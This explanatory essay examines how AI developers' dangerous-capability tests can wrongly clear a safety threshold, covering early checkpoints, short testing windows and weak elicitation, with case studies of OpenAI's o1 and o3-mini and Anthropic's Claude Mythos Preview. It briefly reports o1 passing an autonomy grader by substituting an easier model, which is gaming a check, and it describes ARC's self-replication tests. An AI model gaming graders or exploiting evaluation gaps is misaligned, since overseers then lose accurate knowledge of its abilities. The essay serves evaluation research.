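# Early Checkpoints, Short Tests and Weak Elicitation: How AI Capability Tests Can Wrongly Clear a Danger Threshold

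## How a test score becomes a decision that a threshold was not crossed

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe levels of dangerous ability and what the company promises to do if a model reaches them. These levels are usually called capability thresholds. One example is the ability to help a person with only basic training make a known biological weapon. The promised responses include extra safeguards, a delayed release and sometimes a halt to further training. Developers test whether a model has reached a threshold, then make a formal decision called a threshold determination. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research centre on AI governance, these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

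A developer may wrongly rule that a harmless model is dangerous, which wastes time and money. Or it may rule "not crossed" for a model that has reached the threshold. This second error is a false clearance, and it means the developer does not apply the safeguards it promised. Three testing practices make false clearance more likely: testing an earlier snapshot of the model than the version released, testing for only a short time, and testing with poor prompts, tools or settings.

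### One determination, step by step

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in December 2024. The accompanying system card, a public document in which a developer reports how it tested a model, sets out most of the steps from a test score to a decision that a threshold was not crossed (OpenAI, 2024).

The procedure starts with a threshold that the company has written down in advance. When OpenAI tested o1, it used its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, which graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only High and Critical and defines them by what a model could do. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach High is by being able to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended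 targets. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat.

No developer can directly test whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Letting a model attack a well-defended company would be a crime, and letting novices try to make a pathogen would be worse. Developers therefore use indicator evaluations, tests whose scores stand in for the threshold. For cybersecurity, OpenAI chose more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, hacking competition exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. For biology, it used, among other things, questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory protocol. For autonomy, it drew on its own job interviews for research engineers. Developers have to judge how well each test fits its threshold.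 OpenAI pointed out that its interview questions cover about an hour's work, while real machine-learning research takes anything from a month to more than a year. The use of such indicators is common across the field. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of research priorities from an international conference, notes that measurable indicators often define the thresholds and that consequential decisions about deployment rest on them.

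Next the team needs a model to test. Because a model keeps changing during development, the team tests a checkpoint, a saved snapshot of the model at one point in its training. OpenAI ran its threshold tests for o1 on a "near-final" checkpoint, then did more post-training and released a later checkpoint. Post-training comes after the main training run and teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools, reason at length and refuse some requests. Without it, a model may respond to a question by adding three more questions instead of answering, because the text of an exam paper continues that way. OpenAI described the late changes to o1 as better formatting and instruction-following, and judged that the earlier test results still applied.

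Post-training can hide a dangerous capability from a test, because a model that refuses a dangerous request scores the same as one that could not have fulfilled it. To avoid this, developers test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's older term for this is pre-mitigation model. In a persuasion test from the o1 system card, the safety-trained o1 refused to write political messages, so OpenAI reported a result only for the pre-mitigation version.

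Testers then have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. Suppose a model abandons a hacking exercise after its first idea fails. A tester can rewrite the prompt to tell it to try at least three approaches, which takes little effort. Giving the model extra training on similar tasks takes much more. OpenAI lists prompting, custom training and scaffolding among its elicitation methods for o1.

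A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A language model on its own only produces text, so the scaffold picks a command out of that text, runs it and feeds the result back. Test scores can depend heavily on the harness. In the o1 card, OpenAI's smaller model o1-mini scored 100% on ordering synthetic DNA online with a web-browsing harness from a testing company called Ranger, and 0% without it. But no one harness was best at everything. When asked to look up a published gene sequence, o1 itself scored 17% with Ranger's harness and 83% without it.

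The last setting is the inference budget, the number of tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes), steps or attempts that a model may use on a task. In the hacking challenges, OpenAI allowed o1 up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt and 12 attempts per challenge, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. Allowing more attempts can raise the score a lot. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

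After testing, OpenAI's Preparedness team compares the scores with cut-offs that suggest a risk level and passes them to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders from different departments. The group rated o1 medium risk overall, with medium for persuasion and weapons and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The low cybersecurity rating meant OpenAI had concluded that o1 did not advance real-world hacking enough to reach the medium threshold.

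The 2025 framework makes the sequence more explicit. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test beforehand, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", meaning evidence that takes longer to gather, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. The group also considers other evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The company then publishes the scope of testing, the results for each area and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

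### What hangs on the ruling

Under the rules that applied to o1, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or below. Under the 2025 framework, a model at High needs safeguards against the specific danger before release and tighter security during development. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

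None of this applies to a threshold ruled "not crossed". Under the OpenAI framework, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action if the automated scores stay below their cut-offs. Models that OpenAI derives from a cleared model, by further training or by compressing it into a smaller version, ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability. A false clearance can therefore carry over to later models.

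Developers do sometimes decide that a threshold was crossed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might be at that level. It changed its position after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, and the new designation required stronger safeguards. Decisions other than release now also depend on such assessments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it is released to the public.

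The details vary by company. OpenAI ties each named threshold to specific safeguards, though it was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one of them. Anthropic's original policy set capability levels and required safeguards, and included a promise to pause if the company could not put those safeguards in place. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes Risk Reports and their external review central.

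### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a practice server during a test without cheating, it has the ability, and objections to the prompts or tools don't change that. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have written a correct command in a format the scaffold could not read, run out of steps just before the end, or refused. A failure caused by a fixable fault in the set-up is called a spurious failure, and it scores zero just as a real one does.

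There is a logical reason for the difference. To say that a model has a dangerous ability is to say that some way exists for a user to get the dangerous result out of it. One success is enough to prove that. To say that the model lacks the ability is to say that every way a determined user might try would fail, and testers can only ever try some of them. Put a little more formally, let *S* be all the set-ups open to a skilled and well-resourced user, and *T* the smaller set that the testers tried. Then, leaving aside luck and false passes,

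best score over *T* ≤ best score over *S*.

The difference between the two sides is the elicitation gap. It is zero if the testers used the best set-up, and it can't be negative. *S* also tends to grow after release, when the determination has already been made, because people invent better scaffolds.

OpenAI accepts this reasoning in its own documents. In the o1 card, it called its results a lower bound and said that further prompting, extra training, longer runs and different scaffolds might bring out more capability. In its 2025 framework, it commits to testing with the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, yet it still treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". But a developer who rules "not crossed" is claiming that the model's best performance lies below the threshold, and a lower bound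 on that performance cannot establish this.

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from January 2025, describes the argument companies had relied on, that a model must be safe to release if it cannot do dangerous things. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told the magazine that the companies implicitly used low scores to make this case. For some years, models failed nearly everything by such a wide margin that a poor test set-up was unlikely to change the decision. It can change the decision once a model's real ability is near the threshold.

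The inequality also explains why the three practices mostly lower the measured score. Short testing keeps *T* small, since testers have less time to repair a broken tool or find a better prompt. Extra days can only raise the best score so far or leave it unchanged. Weak elicitation fills *T* with poor set-ups. An early checkpoint works differently, because it replaces the released model with one that has usually had less training and usually scores lower. But later training sometimes makes a model refuse more or lose some skill, and then the earlier checkpoint may be stronger.

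Other faults can make a test wrongly suggest that a threshold was crossed. A model may have seen the test questions in its training data, or it may find a shortcut that earns the mark without doing the task. In one of OpenAI's autonomy tests, models had to set up a server running a particular AI model, Mistral 7B. The o1 models occasionally passed the automatic grader, but when staff read the passing runs they found major parts missing. In several runs, for example, the o1 models had used an easier model instead of Mistral 7B. OpenAI did not count these runs as passes. An indicator can also be too easy. By early 2025, models had begun to reach top marks on some biology and science tests, which, as Transformer notes, does not by itself make them dangerous.

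So a success needs checking too, but in the o1 round high scores got more checking than low ones. The Safety Advisory Group analysed the data further when a score met an indicator or came close to one. On the autonomy tasks, OpenAI's staff read every passing run. When experts probed a pre-mitigation model for help with nuclear and radiological weapons, any conversation that a first expert rated High or worse went to additional experts, who rated all four such conversations Low or Medium. Low scores had no equivalent rule. OpenAI did look at some failures, and noted that o1 often had good ideas in the hacking challenges but executed them badly. But a low score could stand without a second review, even if it came from a spurious failure.

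## Testing a snapshot that is not the released model

A low score can be accurate for the version tested but misleading about the released model, because the developer may continue training and release a different version, as OpenAI did with o1. The size of the error depends on what changed between the two versions.

### What can change after the test

The smallest changes affect how a model follows instructions and formats its output. If a model misplaces one marker in a command, the scaffold cannot read it and the model gets nothing done on that turn. Over a long task, small error rates add up. Suppose a simulated attack takes 60 tool calls and a single malformed call ends the run. A checkpoint that formats 98% of its calls correctly will get through all 60 in about 30% of runs, since 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30. If later training raises the figure to 99.5%, the model will get through in about 74% of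 runs. Its maximum success rate has more than doubled, although it has learned nothing about hacking. The difference is smaller with the many scaffolds that return an error message and let the model try again.

The base version of GPT-4, which had no post-training, was an extreme case. Outside experts struggled to elicit from it the behaviour they were looking for, so OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) covers two later versions instead.

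A second change is a longer context, which lets the model take in more text at once. Security experts who tested GPT-4 found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in a program if the source code was small enough to fit in its context. A version with a longer context can do the same for larger programs and keep track of longer tasks. Testers can partly make up for a short context with a scaffold that condenses earlier work when space runs out.

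Developers may also continue reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI trains its reasoning models this way, and says this teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. More of this training can teach a model to do things that the tested checkpoint could not do with any prompt. It can also do no more than fix minor errors in the model's tool calls, so an outsider can't tell from the phrase "further post-training" how much the model changed.

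Sometimes the model stays the same and only the settings differ. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that GPT-5.5 Pro has the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses far more computing power for each answer. OpenAI tests the Pro version separately only where it thinks the extra computing power matters, which Mowshowitz finds acceptable in most cases but not all.

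Models also change after release. After publishing o1's system card, OpenAI trained GPT-4o, which was already on the market, to give some kinds of instruction priority over others. On 7 October 2026 it published a new safety card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to two of its models. A threshold determination made at launch applies to the launch version, and users may have a different version a few months later.

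Further reinforcement learning can add ability, while better formatting and instruction following mostly make existing ability usable. Longer context and higher reasoning settings fall between the two, since they let a model apply skills it already has to problems that were previously too big. Both kinds of change matter for a threshold, because the frameworks are about what a person could achieve with the model. A working attack from the released model counts even if an earlier snapshot had the right idea and only garbled the command.

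The difference affects what a tester can do. If an early checkpoint has a skill but writes clumsy tool calls, the tester can repair the scaffold or give the model some extra training, and get a fair idea of what the finished model will do. But no amount of elicitation will reveal a skill that the model will only learn in next month's training.

### Why developers test early anyway

Studies with people take longer than automated tests, which can run overnight on any new snapshot. To measure how much a model helps biology graduates, researchers have to recruit them, give them all the same version, and have experts mark their work. If the developer keeps training the model during the study, the results will apply to an old version. The developer can avoid this only by freezing the model and delaying the release for weeks until the study is finished.

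Early tests also give warning, which matters because staff often use a model long before the public does, and that internal version may already be dangerous. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, available inside the company on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI now requires reviews for the same purpose before a model moves from research to use by employees. METR, the nonprofit tester, has also argued for testing during development. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's views, tests on a fully trained model allow outsiders to give only limited assurances.

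Testing a checkpoint early is fine as long as somebody also tests the later version, but it becomes a problem when the early result is used in place of a final one. OpenAI organised its outside testing of GPT-4o in phases, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a fourth phase in which 65 testers worked on candidates for the final model.

### GPT-4, o3-mini and o3

OpenAI relied on such a substitute in 2023, when it gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, early access to several versions of GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more and set up further copies. The tasks included carrying out a phishing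 attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective, and OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet replicate by itself.

ARC did not have the final version and could not fine-tune the versions it had, so it could neither see what the last rounds of training had added nor use extra training to draw out existing abilities. OpenAI disclosed both limits in the system card, and added that the final version had a longer context and, in some cases, better problem-solving, improvements relevant to what had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI said that ARC would need to run experiments on the deployed model, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge these risks reliably, but it released the model before that work was done. OpenAI did not yet have a framework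 with thresholds, so "probably not yet capable" was an opinion and not a formal clearance.

By January 2025, OpenAI was more careful about which version it tested. Its system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, listed two checkpoints, a near-final one and the one it launched (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI used the near-final checkpoint only for outside testers' attempts to provoke harmful answers and for two persuasion tests with human participants, and used the launched model for everything else. This was a clear improvement on o1, whose threshold tests had used a near-final version.

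OpenAI held that the older results remained valid because the two checkpoints shared a base model and the launched one added only "small incremental post training improvements". It did not support this in the same statement with scores from both checkpoints on the same test. For most of the affected results, the difference between checkpoints probably mattered little, since the outside testers were mainly checking whether the model refused harmful requests. It mattered more for the two persuasion tests, because OpenAI rated o3-mini medium for persuasion, the highest level at which it could release a model. If the last round of training had made o3-mini much more persuasive, those tests would have missed it.

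The practice became a public dispute in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's safety testing. The report was mostly about how little time testers now had, but a former member of OpenAI's technical staff also objected to the use of checkpoints, calling it "bad practice" to release a model other than the one the company had evaluated (Outsource Accelerator, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

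The former employee stated a rule, and OpenAI said that breaking it did no harm in its own cases, so the two positions are closer than they sound. OpenAI may well be right when the last changes are small. But "nearly identical" can describe the training or the dangerous abilities, and the formatting example above shows how a small change in training can make a large change in those abilities. A developer can settle the matter by running both versions through the same tests and publishing the scores.

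Days after the report, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini and concluded that neither had reached its High threshold in any area. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2025), outside assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR, however, evaluated earlier checkpoints, over 15 days. For a separate test of responses to images, OpenAI gave outside testers several checkpoints in turn and pooled the results, so readers can't tell which checkpoint gave which answer.

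### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs, and that it completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had finished in 6 of 10 runs.

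Before anyone credits the extra training, they have to check that nothing else changed. AISI allowed the same inference budget both times, up to 100 million tokens per run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from this range, describes the original scaffold as a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, has a kit of common hacking tools, and condenses its history when the context fills up. AISI mentions no change to this set-up between April and May, though it doesn't state that there was none.

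The bigger worry is that the gap could be due to chance. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded. If the two checkpoints were equally good, all 167,960 ways of distributing those nine successes among the 20 runs would be equally likely. The newer checkpoint gets six or more successes in 31,060 of them, or 18.5%. A gap at least that large in the other direction is just as likely, so two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap of this size or larger about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.37). If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

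Such counts vary. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 2 of 10 runs according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's May post.

Other results make it more likely that the checkpoints really differ. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint never finished it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 runs. If the earlier one also had ten attempts, the p-value for this range alone is about 0.21. An exact test on both ranges together gives about 0.07, which is suggestive but short of the usual standard for significance.

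*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It put the later version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, and the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. The index includes AISI's ranges, so it is not independent evidence, but it also draws on many other tests. Together, the figures make a checkpoint effect probable but do not prove it, and they give little indication of its size.

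According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on 7 April, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* also reports that partners had the newer checkpoint. AISI's April figures therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use, and they stayed uncorrected until May. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why sceptics argued publicly that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Some of them were looking at benchmark scores from the early version.

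No false clearance followed, because Anthropic had already kept the model from general release over its hacking skills. On "The Last Ones", even the early checkpoint had shown it could complete the attack. "Cooling Tower" is more worrying, because a developer that treated finishing that range as its sign of danger would have cleared the early checkpoint but not the version partners were using. AISI concluded that big jumps in capability can happen without a new model release, and that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimates.

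### Testing several snapshots and keeping the highest score

A developer can also look for the ability in more than one snapshot. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran its automated tests for chemical and biological weapons on several snapshots from training and on a helpful-only version. For each test, it reported the highest score from any of these versions as an estimate of the most the model could do. To decide whether a threshold has been crossed, Anthropic looks at the release candidates and at the trend during training.

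Taking the highest score across snapshots helps when a late round of training has weakened the model or made it refuse more, because an earlier snapshot will still show what it could do. The method tends to err on the side of caution, because users may never get the best-scoring snapshot and, with few runs, the highest score is also partly luck. If three snapshots each had a true success rate of 30% and Anthropic ran each one ten times, the best of the three would average about 4.2 successes instead of 3. This bias is acceptable when the aim is to avoid a false clearance, though it makes scores look higher than those of a developer who reports only the final version.

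Expert probing and studies with human participants took longer, so Anthropic didn't use this method for them. It ran them on a helpful-only version of one earlier snapshot, which it chose using automated scores and what its staff knew about the differences between versions. It then compared automated results and concluded that this snapshot had risk-relevant abilities comparable to those of the released model. Anthropic went further than OpenAI had with o3-mini by basing its claim on a comparison of scores.

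Anthropic ruled that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. That ruling depended heavily on the comparison, because it was based mainly on expert probing and human studies of the earlier snapshot. Experts found the snapshot strong at pulling together published knowledge but weak at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. In one study, biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios with its help, and none produced a plan without critical flaws.

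Anthropic also acknowledged that the model reaches the top of the scale on many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests. Two snapshots will look the same on such tests even if one is considerably better, so matching scores prove little. The ruling rested on weaknesses in judgement and open-ended scientific reasoning, which automated tests measure less well than knowledge. The released model may have had the same weaknesses, and Anthropic had reasons to think so, but the people who found them had worked with a different version.

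## How OpenAI's o1 was tested in December 2024

OpenAI's o1 is the best publicly documented case of a company testing one version of a model and releasing another. OpenAI eventually named the tested and released versions, one of its employees discussed the difference in public, and several outside organisations tested o1 before its release. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1, with a system card, on 5 December. The full o1 scored lower than the preview on several of the card's tests of dangerous abilities.

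### Which version OpenAI tested

The first edition of the card did not name the checkpoints tested. In the section on thresholds, OpenAI mentioned that it ran those tests on a near-final o1 and that the public version's scores might differ. A reader who missed that sentence would have assumed that every score was for the released o1.

On 19 December, OpenAI added a passage explaining which tests had used the version of o1 it released on 5 December and which had used a near-final checkpoint. It had used the release version to test whether o1 refused harmful requests, resisted attempts to trick it into answering, and made up facts. It had used the near-final checkpoint for the Preparedness evaluations, on which it bases its threshold determinations, and for outside red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour. The results on what harm o1 could do therefore describe an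 earlier version than the one the public got.

OpenAI said the older results still applied because the base model was the same and the later training had made only incremental improvements. The card does not give scores from both checkpoints on any threshold test, so readers cannot use it to verify that conclusion. OpenAI also mentioned a final sweep of evaluations before launch, but its description of the checkpoints implies that this sweep used the near-final version.

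### The hacking scores

The cybersecurity rating depended on the capture-the-flag challenges. The near-final o1 solved 46% of those at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level. The older o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI did not use the high-school challenges in any risk rating, so only the two harder sets mattered for the comparison, and o1 solved about half as many college-level challenges as o1-preview.

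OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction following. This is plausible, because a model can fail a hacking challenge for reasons mostly unrelated to hacking, such as finding the hidden text but submitting it in the wrong form. OpenAI rated o1 Low for cybersecurity, the same rating it had given o1-preview.

o1 also scored lower than o1-preview on two other tests. OpenAI's MLE-bench consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. With ten attempts at each contest, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of them and o1 in 24%. The gap was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix, where o1-preview scored 41.3% and o1 scored 40.9%.

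In the section on persuasion, OpenAI noted that the o1-preview results "in this system card" came from the final checkpoint, not the near-final one it had evaluated earlier. The wording implies that this also applies to the hacking challenges. If so, OpenAI compared a finished o1-preview with an unfinished o1.

OpenAI's statements about instruction following also cast doubt on its Low rating for o1's hacking ability. On 5 December, it blamed o1's lower hacking scores mostly on weaker instruction following. On 19 December, it wrote that instruction following had improved after those tests. If both statements are right, the released o1 would probably have done better on the tests used for the rating.

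### Roon's explanation

On the day OpenAI released o1, the technology analyst Dylan Patel complained that it was worse than o1-preview on OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that the company had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the benchmarks had not used the release version. In another thread, he wrote that OpenAI had run the Preparedness evaluations on an earlier checkpoint that "does not follow instructions as well", and that the released o1 was better than the preview in every way that mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz collected these exchanges in his mid-December critique, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.

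Another user asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card. The answer was that progress had become so fast that OpenAI now had to write more of these cards. Roon added that the Preparedness evaluations were meant more to certify that a model is not dangerous than to show off what it can do.

Roon gave no scores, and "better" can refer to anything from essays to computer code. But OpenAI's later addition to the card supports his main claim, that the released model followed instructions better than the tested one. His point about certification is harder to accept. Testing an older version does little harm if a company only wants to advertise a model, because at worst the model looks less impressive than it is. But a test meant to certify that a model is not dangerous has to apply to the version people will use.

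### What outside testers found

METR, the nonprofit tester, also worked with a pre-release checkpoint. It gave o1 a set of multi-step computer tasks and compared its average score with the scores of people who had a fixed time for each attempt. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on that scaffold. METR then adapted the scaffold a little, in part by having o1 choose among six options at each step. With the adapted scaffold, o1 scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about as well as people who had two hours per attempt.

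The comparison with Claude favoured o1, because Claude had only the simple scaffold. The change in o1's own score is more informative, because METR achieved it without any further training.

METR judged that about 70% of o1's remaining failures were probably spurious, even with the better scaffold. In some, o1 had used its tools incorrectly. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, so it could not build a scaffold to match them. According to OpenAI, METR did not consider the two-hour result a good upper bound on what o1 could do with further work. In METR's tests, o1 also succeeded at a task that no public model had managed, which involved working out the hidden rules of a complex environment by experiment.

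Although 70% of the failures were spurious, repairs might not have turned all of those into successes, because a model can still fail with a working tool. Suppose o1 had succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts. Of the 60 failures, 42 would have been spurious. If repairs turned a third of those into successes, the score would rise from 40 to 54. If repairs turned all of them into successes, it would rise to 82. Even the smaller rise is bigger than most of the differences between models in OpenAI's tests.

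US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, also tested an early version of o1 during a limited period of access and published a joint report. That version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes' staff tried it on practice tasks, read the results, changed the prompts and gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors. They then ran the full tests, returned to the practice tasks to reduce the remaining faults, and ran the full tests again. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. Their results might also understate o1's ability because they spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it.

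US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts per challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 18 challenges (45%), while the best comparison models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, each solved 14 (35%). o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts. It also kept solving new challenges late in its message allowance, when the other models had mostly stopped doing so, so a longer allowance might have widened its lead.

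The American institute found o1 better than o1-preview at hacking, while OpenAI found it worse. The two organizations used different challenges and scaffolds, and o1's lead of four challenges in the institute's test is small. If the models were equally good, and each challenge that only one of them solved was equally likely to be solved by either, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. Still, the institute's result is a reason to doubt that o1 was worse at hacking than o1-preview.

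On UK AISI's own 47 challenges, o1 did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the level of a technically skilled person with no security training, o1 solved 79% and Claude solved 90%. At the next level, a security professional with one to three years' experience, Claude solved 46%. The report gives two figures for o1 at that level, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. The higher figure is probably right, because six of the 13 tasks there is 46% and no whole number of tasks gives 36%. UK AISI tried only one agent design and wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

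UK AISI's software and reasoning tests are useful here because o1's results varied so much from task to task. These are success rates for single attempts:

| Task | o1 | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the rule that a function follows | 84% | 82% | 51% |
| Find information in stored papers and websites | 73% | 54% | 41% |
| Answer questions using tools that may be faulty | 24% | 73% | 72% |
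| Build a simple web interface for a program | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the mistake in another agent's work | 40% | 80% | 50% |

The fall from 73% to 24% on the task with faulty tools is far too large to be due to chance, since UK AISI ran the task 10,000 times. US AISI and UK AISI did not explain the fall. The most obvious possible cause is the early version's trouble with tool calls. But o1 also did badly at finding the mistake in another agent's work, which depends more on careful reading than on tools, though that score comes from only 50 attempts. The agent used for these tasks may also not have suited o1. UK AISI had adjusted it after practice runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and did not try to raise scores beyond fixing serious errors.

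### Mowshowitz's criticism and the case for OpenAI

Mowshowitz wrote his first draft thinking that the card described the released o1. Many of the scores were so low that he refused to believe them. When he realised that OpenAI had tested a different version, he rewrote the piece to focus on that.

His main complaint was that OpenAI had published the results under the name o1, alongside the release of o1, when the tests were meant to find out whether o1 was dangerous. He also objected that the card had no results for o1 pro, which uses more computing power for each answer. He thought the near-final checkpoint could do more than its scores suggested, because the autonomy and cybersecurity tests had probably suffered from the kind of spurious failure that METR found. He wrote to OpenAI on 11 December to ask which parts of the card applied to the released models, and had no substantive answer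 by the afternoon of 13 December. The passage naming the checkpoints appeared six days later.

Mowshowitz wrongly assumed that METR had tested the final o1, because its results looked so much stronger than OpenAI's. METR had also used an earlier checkpoint, which weakens his explanation for OpenAI's low scores. If METR could get a strong performance from an early checkpoint, the choice of checkpoint may not fully explain OpenAI's weak results, and the tools and prompts may have mattered too. But METR used different tasks, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

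He would not have been surprised if o1 deserved a Medium rating in more areas, but he would have been surprised if it deserved a High one. He worried more about later models, since the same mistakes could lead a company to rate a model Medium when it should be High.

The comparison with o1-preview supports the Low rating better than OpenAI's brief defence in the card does. If weak instruction following caused most of the gap between the two models' hacking scores, fixing it would have brought o1 up to roughly the level of o1-preview, which OpenAI had already rated Low. The Low rating would be wrong only if the released o1 was well ahead of o1-preview. The British results also support the rating. On tasks that involved planning and carrying out an attack, o1 failed everything at or above the level of a security professional with one to three years' experience.

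A Medium rating for cybersecurity would not have stopped the release, because OpenAI had already rated o1 Medium overall and its rules allowed release at that level. OpenAI had increased its monitoring for misuse in persuasion and weapons, the two areas it rated Medium, so wrongly rating cybersecurity Low might have meant less monitoring for hacking. That would matter, but much less than releasing a model that should have been held back. OpenAI had also described its results as a lower bound, and even the first edition of the card disclosed that the tested model was near-final.

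The argument about the rules is the strongest part of this defence. The argument from o1-preview depends on the released o1 having only caught up with that model, but the Cybench result and Roon's remarks suggest that it may have gone further. The British results came from an early version with tool problems, so they are little evidence that the finished model was weak. An outsider also can't work out how much room for error there was, because the card does not give the score at which OpenAI would have considered a Medium rating for cybersecurity.

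The evidence supports Mowshowitz's narrower point that OpenAI based its ruling on a snapshot weaker than the model it released, at least at following instructions. But a false clearance also requires that the released o1 had reached a threshold OpenAI ruled it had not, and there is no evidence of that.

### Whether anyone retested the released model

The closest thing to a retest came on 17 December, when OpenAI gave developers access to an updated o1 and released new benchmark scores. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens its most powerful model o1 up to third party developers*, OpenAI reported 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified for the update and 41.3% for o1-preview. The system card gives the same score for o1-preview, which suggests that OpenAI used a comparable set-up both times. If so, o1 had gained eight points since the near-final checkpoint, which scored 40.9%. That is 40 more of the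 500 tasks solved, a larger gain than chance would usually produce, since the standard error is about three points.

OpenAI also claimed in *o1 and new tools for developers* that the update did significantly better than GPT-4o at function calling (calling outside programs in the right format). The early versions that METR and the two institutes tested had struggled with this kind of work.

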